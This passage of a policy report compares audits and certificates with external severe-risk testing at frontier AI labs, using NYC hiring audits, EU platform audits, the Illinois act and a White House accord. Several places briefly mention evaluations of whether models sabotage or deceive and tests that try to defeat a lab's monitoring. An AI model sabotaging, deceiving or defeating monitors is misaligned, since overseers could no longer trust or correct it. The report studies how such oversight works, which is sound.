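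Nothing on this list requires a certificate. The report leaves out broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance, and it says that outside assessments can't replace a lab's internal processes. This suggests that labs treat testing for severe risks as separate from the assurance they buy for customers, which is some evidence against the worry that certificates now define safety. But the report comes from the labs' own trade body and describes what they want rather than what they do.

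The Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. For a narrow test, this protects secrets without limiting the assessor much, but an assessor looking for problems the lab hasn't noticed can't know in advance which information will matter. Fourteen months later, Anthropic was offering METR much more information than the Forum recommended.

### Who gets cited for which claim

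Anthropic's and OpenAI's public documents mostly discuss certificates and severe-risk evaluations separately. The comparison below covers their certificate announcements and trust portals, their frontier safety frameworks, and published accounts of outside work for Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Claim | Support at Anthropic | Support at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The company protects systems and customer data | Attestations and certificates on its Trust Center | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on its Trust Portal |
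| The company manages AI responsibly | ISO 42001, certified by Schellman | No ISO 42001 certificate on its compliance page |
| The company knows which abilities are dangerous | Thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Rules in its Preparedness Framework |
| Models are unlikely to sabotage or deceive | Reviews by METR | Tests by Apollo Research |

OpenAI made the same distinction when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked which outside organisations had tested its o3 model before release. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It didn't name an accounting firm or a certification body, but it had little reason to, since the question asked only about tests of the model.

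The main exception is Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments, last updated in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). One part lists nine techniques that the company "may employ" to assess and reduce "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks". The fifth is outside evaluation by METR and the two government institutes. The ninth is "independent validation of our risk frameworks", with the ISO 42001 certificate as an example.

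A line below the list connects it to three sets of commitments, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to define the threshold at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below it. ISO 42001 doesn't set such a threshold, and nothing public shows that Schellman checked the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

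Anthropic's line about the Seoul commitments refers to all nine techniques together, not to the certificate alone, and the summary describes the Responsible Scaling Policy in a separate part that doesn't mention the certificate. But someone reading quickly could conclude from the wording that an accredited auditor had validated Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risk. Anthropic could prevent that mistake by stating which techniques apply to which risks.

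This is weak evidence that assurance has changed what Anthropic calls safety, because the certificate appears alongside METR's evaluations and hasn't replaced them. It would be a replacement if, for example, Larkspur had supported a claim about weapons first with an evaluator's findings and later with a certificate instead. Outsiders could check for such a change in old versions of a lab's documents, without access to the lab.

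### More outside testing alongside certificates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased outside testing for severe risks while buying assurance aimed at customers. Anthropic got its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report that October and another review in March 2026, and by October 2026 it had six people inside the company. OpenAI already used outside testers for o3 in 2025, and now has agreements for four organisations to work on its premises. We would not expect this pattern if certificates had made the labs lose interest in severe risks or let them turn evaluators away.

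But outside testing can grow even while certification takes people away from work on severe risks. Suppose Larkspur's catastrophic risk team grows from 50 people to 70 in the year Larkspur gets certified, but would have grown to 90 without certification. An outsider would see that the team had gained 20 people, but not that it was 20 people smaller than it would have been.

Other factors could also explain the growth. The labs' models became more capable, which gave the labs more to test, and their revenue grew, which could pay for both certificates and evaluations. Both companies had made public promises in September, before they announced their agreements, and had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Competition and public pressure therefore probably explain more of the recent growth than ISO audits do.

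The number of outside evaluators is also a poor measure of a lab's own effort. METR says that AI companies have given it access and credits for using their models, while donors fund much of its work. More METR staff at a lab therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lab has moved any of its own money or people to catastrophic risk. The lab does have to spend some staff time answering questions and setting up secure access, and this may fall to the same security engineers who prepare for its SOC 2 report.

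OpenAI is a weak comparison case. Its compliance page doesn't list ISO 42001, but it also expanded outside testing, which makes it less likely that the certificate led Anthropic to do so. The comparison doesn't show whether certificates slow such work, because OpenAI also buys other kinds of assurance and the two companies watch each other too closely to be independent cases.

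## What auditors checked when law required AI and platform audits

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly choose which assurance to buy and which evaluators to give access. Some companies in other industries have less choice. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to hire an auditor to check certain hiring software for bias, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire one every year to check whether they comply with the act. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk. But the New York law specified an exact number for auditors to calculate, while the EU law gave them duties with few definitions, so the two laws suggest how auditors might act if the law required them to check a frontier lab.

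### The number New York requires

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects applicants,

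impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a bank, and its screening tool advances 50 of the men and 22 of the women. The selection rates are 25% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88. That passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

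Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 1/9, or 0.11.

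The ratio also leaves out age, disability and whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would do very well on it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that some auditors had tested tools on invented applicants with randomly generated scores, so those tests could not show how the tools treat real applicants.

### What the New York audits contained

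Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The most common auditors were Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, with 20% of the reports each, and BABL AI, with 16%. Nearly every audit covered only the groups the law lists. The required calculation is so well defined that the audit firm Eticas.ai built software to help employers comply, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

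Most published audits stayed close to the legal minimum, though some auditors wanted to do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria for these audits that add governance and risk assessment to the ratio. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and found that some auditors also sold wider advice, which two of them described as more lucrative than the audit.

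A fixed metric still has the clear advantage that it can produce results the client won't like. In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, at least one ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance*, an earlier study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), reported a share of ratios rather than audits, and only 9 of the 386 ratios in its sample (2.3%) were that low. But an audit with two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

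The ratios are less reliable than they look because many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the calculation leaves those people out. Suppose another 50 people applied to the bank without stating their sex, and all of them were women. Including them would lower the women's ratio from 0.88 to 0.59 if the tool rejected them all, and raise it to 1.92 if the tool advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same extreme assumptions to the audits that disclosed how many people were left out, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

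The rules also leave some choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance hardly mentions sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. An auditor can therefore be generous even when the rules set an exact formula, though much less so than when they use a word like "adequate".

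### Employers decided whether the law covered them

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a bank has to hire an auditor if it gives a software score a weight of 40% and gives an interview and a written test 30% each. Another bank that uses the same software and also gives its score 40% doesn't need an auditor if it gives the interview 45% and the test 15%.

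In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so employers of less educated workers may differ.

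Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law. It may not use such tools, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Several auditors told the researchers about clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the full set of audits conducted.

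Frontier labs would find it harder than employers to define themselves out of a law. An employer can argue that Local Law 144 doesn't apply because it gives an interview more weight than the software, but California's SB 53 identifies large developers by computing power and revenue. Access is probably the more relevant problem for labs. Local Law 144 binds employers, but the software vendors usually hold the data, and some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had to press vendors hard to get it. Similarly, if a law required a company that builds a product on Larkspur's model to have the model's safeguards checked, the company would depend on Larkspur, because only Larkspur could show an auditor how they work.

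### Who checked the auditors' work

New York's State Comptroller, an elected official who reviews public spending, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The team also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the right department.

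Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the two reviews provided no information about employers that hadn't.

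Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive investigations from the city department, which has a new commissioner, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Until then, an auditor who did poor work had little reason to fear that the city would notice. The chance of exposure, which is part of DeAngelo's condition for when a soft report benefits the auditor, was low even though the reports were public and anyone could redo much of the arithmetic.

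### How EY and KPMG defined Europe's terms

DSA audits are much broader, covering all the duties that the act places on very large platforms, from explaining how they recommend content to reducing risks to society. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", the stronger of the two levels that accountants use. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", under the article of the act reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

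Unlike the New York work, much of this business went to the Big Four. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines EY's reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's report on TikTok, all from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY also audited Google Search and Pinterest, as the references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) show. The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, the standard Brown recommends for AI assurance. Auditors using this standard usually inspect records, watch procedures, interview staff, confirm facts with outsiders and repeat procedures to see whether they work.

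Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors handled three duties that involve algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
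| Show no ads based on profiling to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, which left age checks unexamined |
| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Found that advertisers can't select such data | Relied on contracts that made the data controller responsible | Tested whether a filter blocks forbidden keywords |

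The second row shows how a definition can decide whether a platform passes its audit. Suppose a 14-year-old tells Instagram that she is 25. If "reasonable certainty" means the age a user states, Instagram can treat her as an adult and still pass, even if everything she watches suggests that she is still at school. EY had to choose a definition because the act doesn't supply one. Its definition was easy to check, but it left out the harder question of whether Instagram could tell that she was lying.

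The ads in the third row raise a similar problem. An advertiser may be unable to select "people with diabetes" but still reach many of them by choosing people who watch videos about blood sugar. An auditor who checks the menu of options, the contracts or the keyword filter won't find this, because someone would have to look at who receives the ads.

Solarova and colleagues propose doing that with simulated users. A researcher could create accounts with different ages and habits, let them browse, and record which ads each one receives. They cite research that used such accounts to test TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who only checked that TikTok offers explanations would have missed that these were false.

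Their criticism deserves somewhat less weight because they saw only the public versions of the reports and favour a rival method they helped develop. EY may have given its accuracy figures in a confidential annex. The act requires an audit every year, and auditors may have improved their methods since the first round. But the definition of "reasonable certainty" is in Meta's public report, whatever the annexes contain.

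### KPMG's negative conclusions

TikTok's audit is the best evidence that a large accounting firm will give a paying client bad news when the law requires an audit. KPMG gave negative conclusions on some duties. On recommendations, it wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its systems during the year. On the wider duty to protect minors, it declined to give an opinion because the European Commission had already opened proceedings against TikTok.

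The differences between these conclusions partly reflect how demanding the auditors' questions were, so they don't necessarily mean that TikTok behaved worse than its rivals. EY checked Facebook's option for changing recommendations at one point in time and concluded that it worked. KPMG asked whether TikTok's option had worked throughout the period and couldn't tell. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors tended to reach negative conclusions where they admitted a limit, while they gave positive ones to claims with little published support.

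If customers and regulators read opinions that way, companies have one more reason to seek a narrow audit. But two firms and four reports are too few to show whether the difference comes from the firms, the platforms or the individual audit teams.

### The duty to assess risks to society

The DSA's rules on "systemic risks" are the part of the act that most resembles a duty on frontier labs. Very large platforms must identify and assess the risks their services create and take measures to reduce them, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. The risks include illegal content and threats to elections, public security, health and children. The act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Solarova and colleagues note that the Commission's rules on evidence are equally general, requiring it to be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

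A platform's auditor must therefore decide whether a company has properly assessed a danger that nobody has defined precisely, which is much like the question about Larkspur's virus safeguards. The three duties in the table are narrower, so they are only indirect evidence of how auditors decide this. Still, if an auditor can interpret "reasonable certainty" about a user's age as the age the user states, it has even more room to interpret "systemic risk". Other research cited by Solarova and colleagues found that sampling methods varied widely across the audit reports, and that some firms relied heavily on the platforms' self-reported data.

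A vague legal duty can easily turn into a check of documents without anybody intending it. Suppose a law required Larkspur to keep the risk of weapons misuse "adequately low" and to hire an auditor to confirm it. The auditor has to sign an opinion that another professional could defend, and two experts might disagree about "adequately". So the auditor asks how Larkspur defines the word. Larkspur replies that a risk is adequately low when the safety team has run the virus evaluation, compared the score with the company's threshold and got an executive's signature. The auditor can check all of that. It finds the test record, the threshold and the signature, and gives a positive opinion without assessing whether the threshold is too high.

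The definition could be stricter, and the auditor could refuse to accept this one. But a stricter definition would take more work, require biologists and risk an argument with the client that the auditor might lose. The auditor would face this pressure even if a public fund paid it, because the pressure comes from having to defend a judgement as well as from the fee.

Some of the EU audits also tested products directly. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, and KPMG tested TikTok's keyword filter. In both cases the auditor could say in advance what a working system would do. Auditors seem to prefer questions with checkable answers, which can include product tests if someone specifies them. If a law required an auditor to rerun Larkspur's virus evaluation on the released model, the auditor would probably do so, much as auditors in New York calculated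 the impact ratios required there. The law would also have the same weakness as New York's, because a lab could comply without examining any danger outside the test.

### What companies changed afterwards

Under the DSA, an auditor whose opinion isn't positive must recommend specific measures and a timetable, and the platform has one month to adopt a report that says how it will carry them out or explains why it won't. This is stronger than anything in Local Law 144, which lets an employer publish a very poor ratio and do nothing about it. But Solarova and colleagues studied what the auditors wrote, not what the platforms did next, so their work can't show whether the negative conclusions in TikTok's audit led to better controls.

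The evidence of change from New York is mostly anecdotal. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits got clients to think about responsible AI and put it into their company's language. Another had clients who were "frugal" with data at first but gave full access once the early results suggested a problem. These accounts come from people who sell audits, but they are more believable because several of the same interviewees were blunt about the law's failures.

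Wright and colleagues found a more definite change at one company, which stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York to comply with Local Law 144 but still uses them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters choose people without the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters.

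## New audit requirements for frontier developers

Frontier labs will soon have to buy audits that few of their customers have asked for. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year to check how they manage catastrophic risk. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Both sets of audits concern dangers that the bank's questionnaire to Larkspur left out, such as models that help with weapons or break into other people's systems.

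### What the Illinois act requires

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its two most demanding requirements start a year later.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a frontier safety framework. It must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The act uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53. A company that reaches them later gets 90 days before the audit duty applies.

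The Illinois act lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds a lab uses to spot dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. Larkspur must include its research cluster in both the framework and the audit, though it could leave the cluster out of an ISO 42001 certificate. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

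The auditor checks compliance only with "this Section", meaning the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would check whether Larkspur has a process for responding to incidents, but needn't check whether it reported last month's incident on time.

The auditor's report must include:

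- whether the lab has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the lab's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to enforce them
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed
- the names of the people who took part, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts
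- the lead auditor's signature.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. Most specialist evaluators get less access under their contracts. The lab can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or limiting note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The lab can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but the lab can make the same redactions for them, so the officials who enforce the act may never see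 the most important passages.

### How independent the auditor has to be

The act bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The lab may pay the auditor, but can't "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

Under the act, developers still pay their own auditors. Larkspur can't pay its auditor $100,000 less for a harsh report, but it can hire a different firm the next year. In DeAngelo's condition, the auditor's incentive to write a soft report comes from future fees, which the act doesn't address.

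The act doesn't define "financial interest" either. Shares in the lab would clearly count. It is much less clear whether a contract to resell the lab's models would, and some of the Big Four have large alliances with labs or their partners. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that accountants use for rules that include independence, so a court might interpret it as banning such alliances. The act doesn't forbid a firm from auditing a framework it helped to write, though the firm would probably have to disclose the conflict.

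Illinois doesn't license auditors, register them or recheck a sample of their work, and its penalties apply only to developers. An auditor that was too lenient with Larkspur would mainly risk its reputation. That risk is greater than for an ISO 42001 auditor, whose report normally stays confidential, because the Illinois report will be partly public and name the auditor.

The state will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. For now, that money pays only for the state's own work. Legislators could use a similar fee to pay auditors from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, which could help make the auditors more independent.

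### Auditing a threshold for biological weapons

Suppose Larkspur's framework requires the safety team to run the virus evaluation before the company releases a model or lets its staff use it widely. The evaluation is a set of questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses. If the model gets 60% or more of them right, Larkspur must add strong safeguards and get the board's approval. Otherwise, one executive can approve the release.

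Larkspur's newest model scores 52%. The executive approves it without the extra safeguards, and the auditor arrives some months later.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur published a framework that explains its thresholds | The framework on its website | It did |
| Larkspur tested the model it released | Test logs and release records | The versions match |
| Larkspur applied its own rule correctly | The score and the approval | 52% is below 60%, so one signature was enough |
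| Larkspur reviewed the result before wide internal use | Access records and the date of approval | Staff had used the model widely for three weeks before the review |
| Larkspur reported the result honestly when it released the model | The public summary and the full results | They agree |

The audit found that hundreds of people at Larkspur had used a model for three weeks that nobody had cleared, which neither a SOC 2 report nor a typical product certificate would have revealed. The auditor now has to decide whether one late review is a "material" deviation and whether Larkspur has still "substantially" complied. The act defines neither word, so the auditor has the same freedom that EY had in interpreting "reasonable certainty" under Europe's platform law.

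Suppose the auditor also finds a memo in the test records showing that Larkspur had given the same questions to professional virologists, who averaged 45%. The model therefore did better than the experts, but Larkspur released it without the strong safeguards because it scored below the company's 60% threshold. Can the auditor object?

### Why the auditor mostly can't reject the threshold

The act's wording mostly favours Larkspur. It requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but sets no threshold itself. The auditor recommends ways for the lab to improve its compliance, and Larkspur complied with its own 60% rule.

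A determined auditor could still challenge the threshold. Under the act, a lab's thresholds are meant to show when a model has become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. A threshold well above the experts' own score arguably doesn't show this. Larkspur could reply that answering questions is much easier than helping someone through months of laboratory work, and that a model scoring 60% might provide very little practical help. An auditor might not want to accuse a client of breaking the law over a question on which biologists could reasonably disagree.

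The auditor would have a stronger basis for challenging Larkspur's public statements. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkspur had told the public that models below 60% "provide no meaningful help to an expert", the memo would be strong evidence against it. A careful lab would avoid this problem by publishing the number without the claim.

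The auditor can also address the choice of 60% in its assessment of internal controls. It may be unable to write that 60% is too high, but it can report that the executive who chose the figure also runs sales, that no biologist reviewed the choice, and that nobody reconsidered it after the virologists' scores came in. Readers could then draw their own conclusions, unless Larkspur redacted the passage.

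Cooley expects more from these audits, describing them as requiring judgements about model safety and evidence that safeguards work. The act allows auditors to go that far, since its list of contents is a minimum. But the lab chooses the auditor, and a firm that offers to do only what the act requires will probably be cheaper and less troublesome. So Illinois auditors will mainly test whether labs follow their own rules, with some power to challenge plainly unreasonable ones.

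A lab that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Larkspur's release was lawful under its 60% threshold, but releasing the same model with the same safeguards would have broken the act if the threshold had been 40%. Because stricter commitments expose a lab to fines, a lawyer would have good reason to advise vague commitments or a high threshold.

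The fine is too small to matter much. Anthropic reportedly took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. Publicity is probably the stronger influence, and it discourages lax thresholds as well as broken promises. Frameworks are public, so researchers can compare Larkspur's 60% with a rival's 40%. A lab that makes a material change must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Larkspur could therefore raise a threshold on the day it releases a model and explain the change four weeks later, but the auditor would see the dates.

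Checking whether a lab follows its own rules is still useful, because frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises that outsiders couldn't verify. Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed similar reviews in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), before Illinois required them. They argue that such reviews can make companies stick to their frameworks and give staff and outsiders more confidence that they do. They also list drawbacks, including the security risk of giving outsiders access and the damage to a company's reputation if the result is bad. They think companies can partly limit these by copying practices from other industries. The researchers include people from groups that advise on AI policy and from METR, which could carry out such reviews, so they aren't neutral about the idea.

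The act could also reduce displacement, because some work on catastrophic risk will now be audited too. Larkspur's managers will find it harder to move people from the virus evaluation to preparing for a SOC 2 report when an auditor will check both. But the auditor will check the tests named in the framework, so the biologist who could spend two weeks either running 500 fixed questions or exploring freely now has a legal reason to run the questions. If she finds a new danger by exploring, Larkspur has no threshold for it and the auditor has no rule to compare it with.

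### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
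- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The external auditor's job is closer to testing safety here than in Illinois. An auditor who asked whether Larkspur's controls on biological risk were working would have to consider the model that outscored the virologists, even though Larkspur had followed its 60% rule. A serious auditor would test the safeguards by trying to defeat them, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.

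But the accord gives the auditor far less support. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. The promises may still have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

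The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
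| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check them against. An auditor hired early could point out gaps in the draft standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped to design. Stan also points out that no deadline applies to finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date in the table without anybody having examined a model.

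The December wording also differs slightly from the accord's. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work. The new phrase could mean continuous monitoring, which would be more demanding than a yearly audit, or it could be loose drafting, which would let each company decide what its auditor does.

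Neither of these articles names an auditor. The most obvious candidate is Accenture. On 19 September, ten days before the accord, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that Anthropic had chosen the firm for outside safety evaluations. There is no public evidence that Anthropic will count Accenture, or METR, as its auditor under the accord. OpenAI could likewise try to count one of the four organisations it has already given access. Since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", some of the companies might meet the December deadline without hiring anybody new.

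### The EU's duty to use outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a third approach, in which outsiders test the model itself. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and adequate security.

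The duty has two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it has looked early enough and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

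The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but a company could abuse it. Larkspur could advertise for virologists with security clearance who can start next month, get no suitable replies and go ahead without outside evaluators. It would have to explain this to the European Commission's AI Office in its report on the model, so there would at least be a record.

| | Illinois act | White House accord | EU Code |
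|---|---|---|---|
| Main question for the outsider | Did the lab follow the act and its own framework? | Do the lab's controls work? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
| What would happen to Larkspur's 60% threshold | The auditor would mostly accept it | Depends on the auditor | The evaluator could show that it is too high, but Larkspur sets it |
| Who sees the results | The public and the state, with redactions | The board committee | The AI Office |
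| What happens if the lab does nothing | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing specific | Closer scrutiny, and possible fines under the AI Act |

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, though the AI Act's own duties still apply to it. It did sign the accord. A company that does business in the EU and Illinois and has signed both the Code and the accord would need an evaluator for the EU and an auditor for Illinois, and could probably share each one's findings with the other. Sharing would make the findings more useful, since the evaluator could explain what a score of 52% means and the auditor could check whether Larkspur released the same model the evaluator tested.

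### Proposals to license or register auditors

Illinois leaves it to the lab to judge whether an auditor is competent. Two Californian bills and a draft in Congress contain other ideas.

An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage caused by their models. In the earlier insurance example, Larkspur's expected payout for an epidemic was $500 million. If certification removed all of that liability, it would be worth $500 million to Larkspur, five times the $100 million in contracts that ISO 42001 might bring. That would be a stronger reason to buy assurance about catastrophic risk than any customer has given a lab.

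The same shield would weaken the lab's other reasons to be careful. Before certification, safeguards that lowered the chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points saved Larkspur $50 million in expected liability. Afterwards they would save it nothing in liability unless the certifier required them. The public would be relying almost entirely on the certifier's standards, and a certifier that competed for clients would have a reason to keep those standards low. The attorney general could revoke a lax certifier's licence, but would first have to notice that it was lax, and the absence of an epidemic isn't evidence that a certifier is strict. A partial shield, or one that failed when a lab had hidden information, would reduce this problem but also reduce labs' demand for certification.

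AB 1405 is a more modest proposal. It would require auditors who carry out AI audits mandated by California law to enrol with a state agency. Buyers could then see who offers these audits, though enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor was competent. The agency would also take reports of misconduct, including from whistleblowers at audit firms. The bill would not shield developers from lawsuits.

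Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included "independent verification" in a discussion draft dated 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft places it alongside transparency and whistleblower protections for frontier AI, and has a separate section on CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The draft is not binding, but it shows that members of both parties support outside checks on frontier labs.

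A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois act lets a lab comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved, but only if the federal rules require incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The current White House accord wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary and its four layers don't include incident reporting. Congress could instead override state laws altogether, which would end the Illinois audit requirement even if the federal law didn't meet these conditions.

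### Who can do the work

The companies in the accord had four weeks from their December meeting to find auditors. Illinois gives the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the expertise the act will require, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

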